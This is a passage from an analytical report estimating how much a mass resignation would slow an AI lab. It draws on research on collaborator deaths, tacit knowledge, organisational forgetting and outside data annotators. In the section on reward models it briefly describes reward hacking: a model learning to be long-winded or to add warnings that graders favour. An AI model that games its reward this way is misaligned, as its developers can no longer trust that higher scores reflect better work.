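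This may not mean that a lab could lose many of its researchers without harming the work of the rest, because professors often do their research with people at other universities. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that a good network of co-authors made professors much more productive, while the quality of their own department made no difference. Department quality mattered a great deal to PhD students, who did not yet know many people elsewhere.

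In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 5,267 co-authors of 112 leading American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. They matched nearly all of these co-authors to similar scientists whose own eminent co-authors had not died. After the death, the co-authors published about 8 per cent less than the comparison group, with each paper weighted by how often other papers cite its journal. The drop was still about 5 per cent for papers written without the scientist who died. The gap took three or four years to become statistically clear, and it never closed.

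Most of these collaborators had not been close to the star. On average they had written fewer than three papers together, the last of them nine years before the death. Those who worked at the same institution as the star lost no more than those elsewhere, which fits Waldinger's result. The regression coefficients imply a fall of about 17 per cent for the quarter of collaborators whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and about 6 per cent for the others. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the collaborators had lost a source of ideas. They found no evidence that losing a patron contributed to the fall, since it was no larger when the star had recently helped to award research grants.

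Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2015), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied more ordinary researchers. They linked American patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died by the age of 60. They then compared 14,150 surviving co-inventors with 13,350 people whose co-inventors were similar but had not died. Eight years after the death, the survivors earned 4 per cent less, and their output of patents, weighted by citations, was 15 per cent lower. The gap again widened gradually. It was larger for people who had worked together a lot, and most of it was in inventions the two would have made together. Jaravel and colleagues ruled out disruption of the firm as the main cause by checking other inventors there who had never shared a patent with the person who died. In the version published in 2018, they attribute much of a team's value to experience, because people become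 more productive together over time.

The two studies of deaths found different effects on close collaborators. Among the life scientists, people who had written ten or more papers with the star did not lose significantly more than casual co-authors, but among the inventors, close collaborators lost much more than others. Perhaps a star's ideas help many people who rarely work with her, while an ordinary inventor is valuable mainly to regular partners. A mass resignation would remove both stars and regular partners.

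These results are compatible with Waldinger's because people who work in the same building don't necessarily work together. At an AI lab they mostly do, since hundreds of people contribute to the same model and code. The lack of an effect on nearby colleagues in German universities is therefore only weak evidence that a lab's remaining staff would work as well as before.

### What the institution loses

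Studies of how a departure affects the remaining colleagues don't count the lost work of the person who left, which is probably the largest loss. If one of ten equally productive professors leaves and the other nine produce as much as before, the effect on peers is zero, but the department's output falls by 10 per cent.

*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) measured this wider loss and compared it with the effect of Allied bombing on university buildings. Losing 10 per cent of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted in the long run. The dismissal of star scientists did much more damage. Losing 10 per cent of a department's buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. These figures show that people were harder to replace than buildings, but they don't translate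 directly into a percentage loss of pace, because a standard deviation measures how widely output varies.

A mass resignation would leave a lab with its equipment but without its people, the reverse of what happened to a bombed university. Waldinger's comparison suggests that losing people is worse, but it may understate the value of what an AI lab keeps. *The returns to physical capital in knowledge production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) examines explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost only generic equipment, which is easy to buy, recovered quickly. Those who lost equipment and materials built up for a particular line of research produced less for a long time. An AI lab's chips are fairly generic, though scarce, but it would also keep its specialised code, training data and records of past experiments. The people who left would have to rebuild these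 elsewhere.

Businesses also find people hard to replace. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, studied about 34,000 unexpected deaths at German firms with fewer than 30 employees, using social security records from 1975 to 2011. In the year after a death, the remaining workers' earnings rose by about 0.6 per cent. Over five years, the increases at an average firm added up to €4,241, or about 13 per cent of the deceased worker's annual earnings. A death should not have changed the remaining workers' pay if the firms could easily have hired somebody equally good.

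Almost all of this increase went to people in the same occupation, who could take over some of the work. When a manager or a specialist died, the pay of people in other occupations fell. The production functions in this report also imply that losing a person raises the value of workers who can replace them and lowers the value of workers who depend on them.

Jäger and colleagues had no data on what the firms produced, so the small wage changes they found don't show that output barely changed. Using a model of hiring, they estimated that replacing a worker must have cost between 65 and 278 per cent of the worker's annual salary to explain the changes in pay and staffing. Surveys of employers usually find a cost of about one month's pay. The cost per person also rises when a firm hires more people at once, so a lab with 900 vacancies would pay more for each replacement than a firm replacing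 one worker.

### When most of a team goes at once

Suppose someone who stays at a lab has lost nine close collaborators. If each loss reduces her output by 5 per cent and the effects multiply, her output falls to 0.95⁹, or 63 per cent, of its former level. It falls to 47 per cent if each loss reduces it by 8 per cent, and to 23 per cent if each reduces it by 15 per cent, the figure for inventors. In the earlier worked case, halving the productivity of the remaining staff raised the loss of cognitive labour from 38 to 53 per cent. At an automated share of 0.6, the midpoint estimated for Anthropic, the same halving would raise the loss from 85 to 92 per cent.

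Multiplying the effects of single deaths could overstate the damage. Two of the nine may have supplied the same ideas, and most lab employees are not stars. Even among the 112 life scientists, the deaths of the most highly cited reduced collaborators' output by about 11 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for the others, although the difference was only marginally significant. People who resign, unlike those who die, can also sometimes hand over their work or answer questions later.

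Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the fall was slow because collaborators could go on using the star's last ideas, and because grants usually ran for three to five years. An AI lab's research cycle is much shorter, so its remaining staff might run out of their former colleagues' ideas within months. In the first few weeks, however, the lab would mainly lose the work the leavers would have done themselves.

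A departure can also make room for other people. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined the fields of 452 star life scientists who died early. They found that the stars' collaborators published far fewer papers in those fields afterwards, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Many of these extra papers came from newcomers to the field, and an unusually large share became highly cited. Perhaps a lab would likewise try ideas that its former research leaders had rejected. But the newcomers came from the rest of science, and a lab that has just lost nine-tenths of its staff has few people left to try anything new.

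Single deaths probably also understate the harm a mass resignation would do, because most of the survivors had other people to work with. The average collaborator in *Superstar Extinction* had also written papers with about three other members of the field's elite. The dead star's closest collaborators went on to publish about 6 per cent more with other people, although this estimate is imprecise. Inventors also change partners often. When someone from a 2002 team applied for another patent within five years before or after, the chance that it included anyone else from that team was only 30 per cent. After a mass resignation, most of the possible new partners inside the lab would have left too.

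Teams that leave together may keep the benefits of having worked together. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye studied American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Inventors who depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents afterwards, but people who had worked together often moved to the same new firm, and those who did became more productive. If an AI lab's teams moved to a rival in groups, the rival would gain their experience of working together as well as their skills. The original lab would have to form new teams from the people who stayed, which might take years if a team's value comes from that shared experience.

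The studies probably understate how much a mass resignation would reduce each remaining person's output. People in the studies lost one colleague and could turn to others, whereas those who stayed at the lab would lose most of their colleagues at once. But nobody has measured the effect of such a loss, so the multiplied figures are only illustrations.

### If a tenth of the researchers do half the work

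Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff and the best 100 do half of the work that AI can't do. Each of those 100 then does, on average, nine times as much of that work as each of the other 900.

Scientific publishing is roughly this unequal. In *Superstar Extinction*, the comparison scientists had an average weighted output of 18.3 in the year of the star's death, but a median of only 8. If output follows a lognormal distribution, as very unequal quantities often do, these figures imply that the top tenth produced about half of the total. The same method gives the top tenth a smaller share, 41 per cent, of output over whole careers. Papers are a poor measure of what a researcher contributes to an AI lab, though, so the top tenth's real share there could be quite different.

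The table compares three departures. As before, agents supply ten times as much labour as the staff, and the task elasticity is 0.61.

| Who leaves | People who leave | Human work that remains | Loss of cognitive labour, α = 0.9 | Loss of cognitive labour, α = 0.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 per cent at random | 900 | 10% | 38% | 85% |
| Everyone except the top tenth | 900 | 50% | 9% | 40% |
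| Only the top tenth | 100 | 50% | 9% | 40% |

In this model, losing the best 100 people does exactly as much harm as losing the other 900. Losing 900 at random does far more harm than either, because only about ten of the best 100 would stay. That number would vary by chance, but about 95 per cent of the time it would be between 5 and 15, and at an α of 0.9 the loss would then be between 34 and 43 per cent.

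In each case, research input falls by less than cognitive labour because the lab still has its chips. With labour's share set at 0.41, based on OpenAI's 2024 spending, the 85 per cent fall in cognitive labour reduces research input by 54 per cent, and the 40 per cent fall reduces it by 19 per cent.

Losing the best 100 researchers would probably not do the same harm in practice as losing the other 900, although the table shows equal losses. If the best 100 leave, the others may also lose their main source of ideas. Suppose they become 17 per cent less productive, like the life scientists who worked on the topics closest to the star's. At an α of 0.6, the loss would then rise from 40 to 48 per cent. If the other 900 leave, the best 100 have to take over their work and may do some of it badly. If that makes them half as productive as before, the loss rises from 40 to 66 per cent, which is still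 less than if the lab had lost 900 people at random.

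## Knowledge that is not written down

Even if the best 100 researchers in a lab of 1,000 stayed, they would struggle with some of their former colleagues' work, because nobody wrote down how to do it. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* says that AI research depends partly on institutional knowledge and long-standing teams, and that frequent departures can interrupt projects.

In the program that trains a lab's largest models, one setting may have taken somebody months to tune while another is a first guess that nobody has revisited, and the two look the same in the code. The people who built the program know which is which, and they also know which improvements they tried without success. When a training run stops improving, they can often tell whether it is broken or merely slow, which keeps them from abandoning a good run or wasting a week of computing on a bad one. They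 also know whom to ask about the parts they don't understand.

Sociologists use the term tacit knowledge for know-how that people use but have not written down, and perhaps could not.

### Copying a laser from a paper

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory first operated in 1968 and announced in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed scientists at the seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at the North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he interviewed had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or brought in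 somebody who had worked at one.

The laboratories left some gaps in the written sources deliberately, because they were competing. One scientist said he told visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". But the builders also didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A second laboratory found the machining impossible. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape, a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins reckoned that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

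Collins's 1985 book *Changing Order*, which the web page *Collins* quotes, adds that nobody succeeded in building the laser when their informant was a "middle man", someone who hadn't built one himself. So a research manager who knows about a technique only from meetings may be unable to teach it to anyone.

Better records would help to some extent. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a set of Russian measurements that other scientists managed to repeat only about 20 years later, after years of effort. Collins suggests that experiments would be easier to repeat if scientists added a little more information to their reports.

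An AI lab has a great advantage over these laboratories because it can copy a program exactly. With the old code, the same data and the same kind of chips, the remaining staff could probably repeat the last training run without understanding why it worked. But research consists largely of changing things, and they would have trouble doing that without this understanding.

### The warhead material that came out too pure

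MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the same idea to a whole technology. They argued that if weapons design stopped and the designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important, though qualified, sense. Anyone who wanted to build them again would have to partly reinvent them.

The United States had to do something similar with Fogbank, a classified material in some of its nuclear warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. The programme needed new Fogbank, which the agency had last made in the 1980s. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it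 had retired or left. Most of the old production facilities were also gone.

The agency rebuilt the process from historical records. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports, citing a Los Alamos journal, that the new Fogbank was purer than the old and didn't work as intended, because the warhead needed one of the old impurities. The agency had to change the process to put the impurity back. Something similar could easily happen at an AI lab if a new engineer tidied up an old training program and removed an oddity that the results depended on.

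The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, about 2 per cent of the programme's estimated cost of $3.1 billion. The money went on fixing production ($22 million), developing an alternative material ($23 million), and keeping an idle assembly plant ready ($24 million).

Lost knowledge was only one cause of the delay. The new factory opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules, and GAO notes that the programme was delayed by almost exactly the same amount of time. The agency had also neglected a small pilot plant where it could have practised. In a reply included in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied having forgotten the recipe but admitted that the departure of experienced staff had made the job harder. It also claimed that the new Fogbank was at least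 as good as the original. Fogbank is therefore a good example of knowledge that an organisation lost and then recovered with difficulty, but the loss accounts for only part of the year's delay.

### How fast an aircraft maker forgot

Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, measured the rate at which a company loses experience, using Lockheed's records for the 250 L-1011 airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took about a sixth as many hours of labour as the first. Then the hours began to rise again. If a company kept all its experience, this should not have happened, so Benkard used a formula in which experience fades:

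experience this month = δ × experience last month + planes built last month

The best estimate of δ, the share of experience kept each month, was 0.96. At that rate, Lockheed would have kept 61 per cent (0.96¹²) of its experience after a year without production, and half after 17 months. Doubling its experience reduced the hours per plane by 35 to 40 per cent. Together these figures imply that a year's pause would have added 36 to 43 per cent to the hours each plane took.

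A company can lose knowledge even if no individual worker forgets anything. Lockheed laid people off when orders fell and often could not rehire them when orders recovered. Its union contract also gave existing employees first claim on vacant jobs, so filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into work that was new to them.

The same formula suggests how long a lab might take to recover. Suppose a mass resignation destroys nine-tenths of a lab's stock of experience, but the lab somehow keeps doing as much research as before. At Lockheed's rate, the stock would recover to 45 per cent of its former level after one year and 79 per cent after three. If the lab did only half as much research, the stock would be at 25 per cent after one year and could never rise above half its former level.

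Know-how about AI probably goes out of date faster than know-how about airliners, which would make a mass resignation less harmful because much of what the leavers knew would soon have been useless anyway. If half of a lab's experience became obsolete every six months, a lab that kept up its research would be back to 78 per cent after a year. Benkard provides some support for this, having found that only about 70 per cent of the work carried over between two versions of the L-1011, which the same plants built at the same time. A lab that changes the design of its models may lose at least as much.

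These are illustrations, not forecasts. Benkard inferred the forgetting from production figures without observing who left, and a lab's remaining researchers would still have their own experience.

### How few people a program depends on

Software is closer to what an AI lab makes, and open-source software has a public record of who wrote each part. Researchers use this record to calculate a project's truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would put the project in serious trouble. The name refers to developers being hit by a truck.

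Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, calculated the truck factor of 1,932 popular projects as the size of the smallest group who were the main authors of at least half of the files. It was one person in 57 per cent of the projects and two in another 25 per cent. The highest was 26.

Having two people who understand something is good protection against ordinary turnover but little protection against a mass resignation. If a tenth of the staff leave at random, the chance that both go is 1 per cent. If nine-tenths leave, it is 81 per cent, and a lab would then need 22 people who understood a program to have a 90 per cent chance that at least one of them stayed. If a lab's programs had the same truck factors as these open-source projects, between 72 and 85 per cent of them would lose all their main developers. A lab pays whole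 teams to work on its most important code, so its truck factors may be higher, but no lab publishes them.

Projects sometimes survive such a loss. Avelino and colleagues found 315 projects in which none of the main developers had contributed for at least a year. New developers took over 128 of these (41 per cent), and in 86 per cent of those cases one newcomer was enough. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study with 36,464 projects, including many small ones. About 90 per cent had lost all their main developers at least once, and only 27 per cent of those had attracted a new one. Older projects with more contributors were more likely to recover.

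Many of the projects probably ended because nobody wanted them any more or nobody would do the work for free, so these rates don't show how often strangers fail to understand abandoned code. Avelino and colleagues also surveyed 33 developers who had taken over a project. Most had done so because they used the software themselves, and their main difficulties were a lack of time and getting permission to change the code. That is encouraging for a lab, which can pay people and give them permission. But the survey left out everyone who had tried to take over a project and failed, and keeping a program going is easier than using it to do new research.

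### What changes when agents do the work

Agents can leave a much fuller record of their work than people do, because a lab can store each instruction they receive, each command they run and each result. These logs include failed attempts, which a researcher may not write down, and other agents can search them. Agents also don't resign. Agents at OpenAI already run for more hours than people work, so a large part of the research there may leave such a record.

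An agent does not remember its work the way an employee does. A model's weights don't change while it works, so whatever an agent discovers is lost to later agents unless the agent writes a note, or the lab keeps the logs or trains a new model on the results.

Logs are also better at recording what happened than at showing which details mattered. A perfect log of Fogbank production in the 1980s might have included the source of the impurity, but its readers would still have had to suspect that the impurity was useful. An AI lab could test such suspicions more easily than a weapons factory. Agents could restore an old training program, change one setting at a time, and see which changes made the results worse. This might take hours if small models are enough, but if a setting matters only at full size, the lab might need a large training run to learn what a former employee could have explained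 in a minute.

The biggest gap in the logs is likely to be human judgement. If three senior researchers agree over lunch that a result is too good to be true, the logs may show only that the experiments stopped, and an agent that reads the logs later may recommend restarting the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that managed the engineering but not the research question. Agents like these would probably be better at working out what an old program does than why researchers distrusted one of its results.

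People may stop learning how the system works. OpenAI's researchers already ask each other for help less often, and in Collins's study know-how spread through this kind of conversation. Asking an agent leaves a written record, but the colleague who would once have answered no longer hears what goes wrong in other people's experiments.

Engineers may learn less from reviewing an agent's code than from writing it themselves. If they gained experience only from the code they wrote, and it faded at Lockheed's rate, writing a fifth as much code as before would leave them with 69 per cent of their former experience after a year and eventually 20 per cent. Individuals would surely lose less than this, because reviewing code must teach them something and most of Lockheed's loss probably came from people changing jobs. Benkard also doubts that one person's skills would fade so quickly.

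Automation changes the effect of a mass resignation in two opposite ways. The people who leave take less knowledge with them, because more of it is recorded in the lab's logs. But the people who stay have less practice at the work, so they are less able to step in where the agents fail.

A lab could measure how much it depends on unwritten knowledge before anybody resigned. It could pick a part of its training software and ask other engineers and their agents to make a change, without help from the people who wrote it, that would take those original engineers a week. If the others finished in two weeks, the logs and the code would evidently hold most of what the original engineers knew. If the change took three months, the lab would know that it depended on them. Repeating the test each year would show whether better agents were making up for people's loss of practice.

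### Relearning once or working worse for years

A lab that loses knowledge may spend time rediscovering it and then work as well as before, or it may work less efficiently for years.

To include the cost of relearning, let *M* be the number of months of research, at the old pace, that the lab has to spend on rediscovering what it used to know. The delay formula then becomes

D = (1 − r) × T + M

A lab that works at half its former pace for a year falls six months behind. If it also has to repeat two months' worth of research, it falls eight months behind. Repeating that research at half pace would take four months, but the formula's first term already counts the slower pace. *M* is usually much smaller than the calendar time spent relearning, because the rest of the lab keeps working. If relearning takes a third of the lab's effort for six months at the old pace, *M* is two months.

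A continuing loss of efficiency reduces *r* instead. Most of the calculations so far assume that experiment compute is as useful after the resignation as before. If a fifth of the experiments now repeat old failures or keep running after they have broken, the lab has in effect lost a fifth of its experiment compute. In the Cobb-Douglas formula with a weight of 0.41 on cognitive labour, that reduces research input by 12 per cent. If the lab also wastes a fifth of its cognitive labour, research input falls by 20 per cent, whatever the weights. With no allowance for duplicated work, the lab in the example would then run at 0.4 of its old pace instead of 0.5, and after a year it would be 7.2 months behind instead of six.

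In this example, relearning delays the lab more than inefficiency does over the first year, but inefficiency may last longer. If the lab returned to full strength and still wasted 5 per cent of its effort, it would fall another 0.6 months behind every year. After a little over three years, this would add up to the two months lost to relearning.

Most of the lost knowledge probably belongs in *M*. The lab can test a setting again, and it needs to repeat a failed idea only once if it records the result. Judging whether a run is broken takes practice, so losing people with that skill would reduce *r* at first, but the effect would fade as the remaining staff gained experience. The losses most likely to last are those that nobody notices. NNSA looked for the cause of its faulty Fogbank because it knew there was a fault. If a lab's models were slightly worse than they could have been because someone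 left without passing on a trick they had invented, the lab would have no reason to look for the cause.

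## Paid experts and annotators outside the lab

Doctors, lawyers, programmers and mathematicians outside the lab write problems for its models and grade the answers, usually as contractors for companies that supply several labs. A mass resignation would not end their contracts, so the lab would keep a good deal of human labour. How much this would help depends on what the contractors do and how much direction they need from the lab's own staff.

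### How human judgements enter training

The most direct way to use an expert is to have her write example answers. She writes a question, her reasoning and the answer, and training software adjusts the model's weights to make that reasoning and answer more probable. Perrigo (2025), in *How Meta's $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry*, describes people with PhDs who write down the exact steps they take to solve a problem, so that models can learn to imitate those steps.

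Judging two answers is quicker than writing one. The model produces both, and an annotator picks the better. The lab uses many of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. In a common version, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so an answer that scores two points more should win 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices people made. The main model then practises on new questions, the reward model scores its attempts, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A limited number of human choices can therefore supply scores for any number of answers. But if annotators tended to pick the longer answer, the model may just learn to be long-winded. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising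 the score without doing the job better.

A rubric is a checklist for grading answers to a question. Each rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has 7 to 20 items, with labels such as "essential" or "pitfall" that set how much each item counts. A judge model checks which items an answer meets, and the reward can be the weight of those items divided by the total weight. If three items have weights of 5, 3 and 1, an answer that meets the first and last scores 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67.

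Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the result, for example by running tests on code. A supplier may also build a task environment, such as a copy of an accounting system in which an agent has to correct an invoice and a script then checks the ledger. *RubricHub* (2026) notes that checkable rewards need a clear right answer, so they are hard to use for open-ended work. People still have to think of the task and write the check, but the lab can reuse both with later models until the task becomes too easy.

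### From crowd work to doctors and lawyers

Scale AI, which started in 2016, built its business on contractors in countries such as India, Venezuela and the Philippines, who earned pennies per task for labelling images or answering simple questions. As models improved, the labs needed people with knowledge the models lacked. By 2025, Scale's contractors included historians and scientists with doctorates. A single annotation could cost as much as $100, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025).

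Its rivals sell much the same thing. Turing finds experts for all the major AI companies, and its chief executive told Perrigo that some subjects now need a whole team of them. Surge AI has passed $1 billion in revenue and has hundreds of thousands of gig workers, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS based partly on Fast Company's reporting.

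The most recent detailed figures are for Mercor, which began as a recruitment company in 2023. In October 2025 it paid over $1.5 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors, who earned $85 an hour on average, according to Data Phoenix's *Mercor raises $350M at $10B valuation*. By September 2026 it claimed to pay over $4 million a day, at an average of $111 an hour, and to have more than 100,000 experts in its network. Dagens PS found that it offered doctors $110 to $250 an hour and lawyers $60 to $150. The average AI trainer earns $31 an hour, and some annotators report earning as little as €3 an hour.

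These people do far less work than the size of the network suggests. At $111 an hour, $4 million a day buys 36,000 hours, or 22 minutes for each of 100,000 people. If Mercor pays out seven days a week, that equals about 6,300 people working 40-hour weeks, spread across all its customers.

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91 per cent of it from companies that build foundation models, and paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to a report by The Information relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). In November its chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed gross sales of $250 million in the latest month, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*.

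Spending by any one lab is less certain. Garrett Lord, who runs the supplier Handshake, told Perrigo in June 2025 that each leading AI company spent around $1 billion a year on human data and that budgets were rising. Lord sells such data, so he may have exaggerated. If he was right, and two-thirds of the money went to people earning $85 an hour, each company bought about 7.8 million hours a year, the working time of 3,900 full-time staff. That is almost four times the 1,000 researchers in the earlier examples, but an hour of grading medical answers adds much less to a lab's research than an hour of finding out why a training method fails.

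### Replacing human labels

Labs can already do without people for much of the grading. In AI feedback, a model compares or scores answers in place of an annotator. *Rubrics as Rewards* also uses two OpenAI models to write the rubrics, because rubrics by human experts are scarce in medicine and science. The models worked from reference answers in existing datasets. *OpenRubrics* (2025) derives rubrics from pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps only those that agree with the label marking the better answer. Both methods get more use out of existing judgements about which answers are good, but they still need some to start from.

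Checkable rewards remove the need for a judge, but people have usually still written the problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has a model write its own. The model proposes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The same model then has to work out the program, the input or the output from the other two. It is rewarded both for solving the task and for proposing a good one. The reward for proposing is zero if the model always solves the task or always fails, and otherwise 1 minus its success rate, so a task it solves in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75. The model therefore learns to write tasks that it can only just solve.

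Although this training used only code, it raised the average maths scores of two models with 7 billion parameters by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Zhao and colleagues' best model averaged 1.8 points higher across maths and coding than earlier models trained on human-written problems in those subjects. The gains also grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. These models are tiny by frontier-lab standards, and all of them had first learned from a great deal of human text.

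A program that runs correctly on a few inputs may still be wrong on others. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) therefore used formal verification, in which software proves that a program meets its specification, and found that a model could keep improving on tasks it had written itself. Conversation has no such check, but *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) improved a model's conversation without training data by using a reward model to score the answers. The paper acknowledges that the reward model's judgement limits how good the main model can get.

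A lab that lost all its outside experts could probably keep improving its models at maths and coding for some time. It would have more trouble with medicine, law and anything else where the right answer is a matter of judgement.

### Where human judgement still helps

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much better people are than models at saying what a good answer requires. It used 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each question without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined their versions. Judge models then tried to identify the better answer without a rubric, with one they wrote themselves, and with the human one.

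Most models that judged directly were right 40 to 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Specialised judges that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58 per cent. Accuracy was 27 points higher with rubrics written by people than with the models' own. The models were good at checking explicit instructions but often missed requirements a person would take for granted, such as places to rest on a walking tour for elderly people. Extra computing power continued to help when people wrote the rubric, but brought sharply diminishing returns when a model wrote it. This suggests that a lab with idle chips and few staff couldn't use the chips to make up for a poor idea of what to reward.

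The gap is probably smaller in ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs of answers in which the worse one looked better because it was longer, tidier or more confident, or in which the reasoning contained errors that didn't show in the final answer. People also wrote the human rubrics and chose which answers counted as correct, which favours those rubrics. The judges included small models such as GPT-4o-mini, so the best models of late 2026 might do better.

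Rubrics written by experts also work as rewards in training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters that were trained with such rubrics to follow complex instructions, and then did better on agent tasks absent from their training. It also cites work in which combining checkable rewards with rubrics worked better than using either alone.

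Researchers still need people to check whether an automatic judge is any good. *RubriX* (2026) introduces a fast judge model and tests it against 29,511 judgements of health conversations by physicians and over 20,000 judgements of legal answers by practising lawyers. Labs can reuse collections like these for years, so checking a judge need not take much new expert time.

The labs still seem to find human work worth buying, since Mercor's sales grew throughout 2026 while its customers' models got better at grading. But some of that growth came from business Mercor took from Scale, and the labs are changing what they buy. In July Mercor bought Deeptune, which designs task environments.

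### How fast labs left Scale AI

On 12 June 2025 Meta announced that it would pay $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI and hire its chief executive. Scale's other customers had been showing it their unreleased products, and the work they ordered revealed their research priorities. They did not want a rival to see either.

Google, Scale's largest customer, had spent about $150 million with the company in 2024 and planned to spend $200 million in 2025. Soha's *CEO Scale AI hưởng lợi từ thương vụ với Meta*, a Vietnamese press account, reports that at least 38 of Scale's 107 generative AI projects in April were for Google, and that Google paused all its work there within 24 hours of the announcement. *How Meta's $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up* (Nguyen, 2025) reports that contractors who worked for Google and for Elon Musk's xAI had few or no projects available to them. Within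 a week Google had talked to several other suppliers. Handshake said that demand had tripled overnight, and Turing said that it had added $50 million of potential contracts in two weeks. Some of Scale's employees moved to rivals almost as quickly. *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (Jackson, 2025) reports that a month later Scale cut about 200 employees and 500 contractors.

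Labs can therefore stop using a supplier in a day and start negotiating with another within a week. It is less clear how soon the new supplier's work becomes as good as the old supplier's. The suppliers who described the rush had an interest in making it sound large, and potential contracts may not lead to delivered work. Google had also been looking for alternatives for more than a year. OpenAI was already winding down its work with Scale, which met only a small fraction of its data needs (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*).

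The labs that switched from Scale still had all their own staff, who knew what they had ordered, what had been wrong with it and what to ask the next company for. Meta needed such people even after buying nearly half of Scale. Researchers in its new lab thought Scale's data was poor and preferred to work with Surge and Mercor, according to Villpress' *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI*. Without staff who could notice the difference, a lab in Meta's position might have just used Scale's data.

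### Outside experts after a mass resignation

Suppose a lab's model gives poor advice about combining medicines. A staff member notices and orders 500 practice cases from a supplier. She writes the instructions, reads the first batch, finds that two of the supplier's doctors grade the same answer differently, and revises the instructions. When the cases arrive, engineers decide how much weight to give them in training, then test whether the model gives better advice or has only learned to add warnings that graders like. The doctors supplied essential knowledge, but they could not have started the project or used its results.

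Agents could do much of the staff's part of this work, such as looking for inconsistent grades and running the tests. The lab could also pay a supplier to manage the whole project. Suppliers already design evaluations, and PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that Mercor spends three times as much on AI inference as on its employees' salaries. But the lab would have to show the supplier its models' flaws and its plans, and that kind of exposure drove Scale's customers away.

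The task formula gives a rough idea of how much outside experts could soften a resignation. Suppose they do a quarter of the work that AI can't do and staff do the rest. The quarter is invented. Their share of the hours could be far higher, but AI can do a good part of the grading. As before, α is 0.6, the task elasticity is 0.61, and agents supply ten times as much labour as all the people together. The last column assumes Cobb-Douglas with a weight of 0.41 on cognitive labour.

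| What happens | Fall in cognitive labour | Fall in research input |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90% of staff leave, and outside experts can take over any of their work | 57% | 30% |
| 90% of staff leave, and outside experts can do only their own work | 79% | 48% |
| 90% of staff leave, and 90% of the outside work becomes useless without them | 85% | 54% |
| 90% of outside experts stop, and staff can take over their work | 17% | 7% |
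| 90% of outside experts stop, and nobody can take over their work | 51% | 25% |

The first row is unrealistic, because an outside expert such as a cardiologist can't rescue an unstable training run. A real lab would probably be between the second and third rows, where outside experts make a difference of at most six percentage points. If they did half of the human-only work instead of a quarter, the loss in the second row would be 70 per cent, so they could matter more at a lab that relied on them heavily. Hiring AI researchers as contractors would help more, but that is closer to replacing the staff than to buying data.

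The harm might take a few months to show. Suppliers would keep delivering what the staff had ordered before they left, and agents could feed it into training by following the existing procedures. The lab would then have to decide what to order next.

### If the contractors stopped instead

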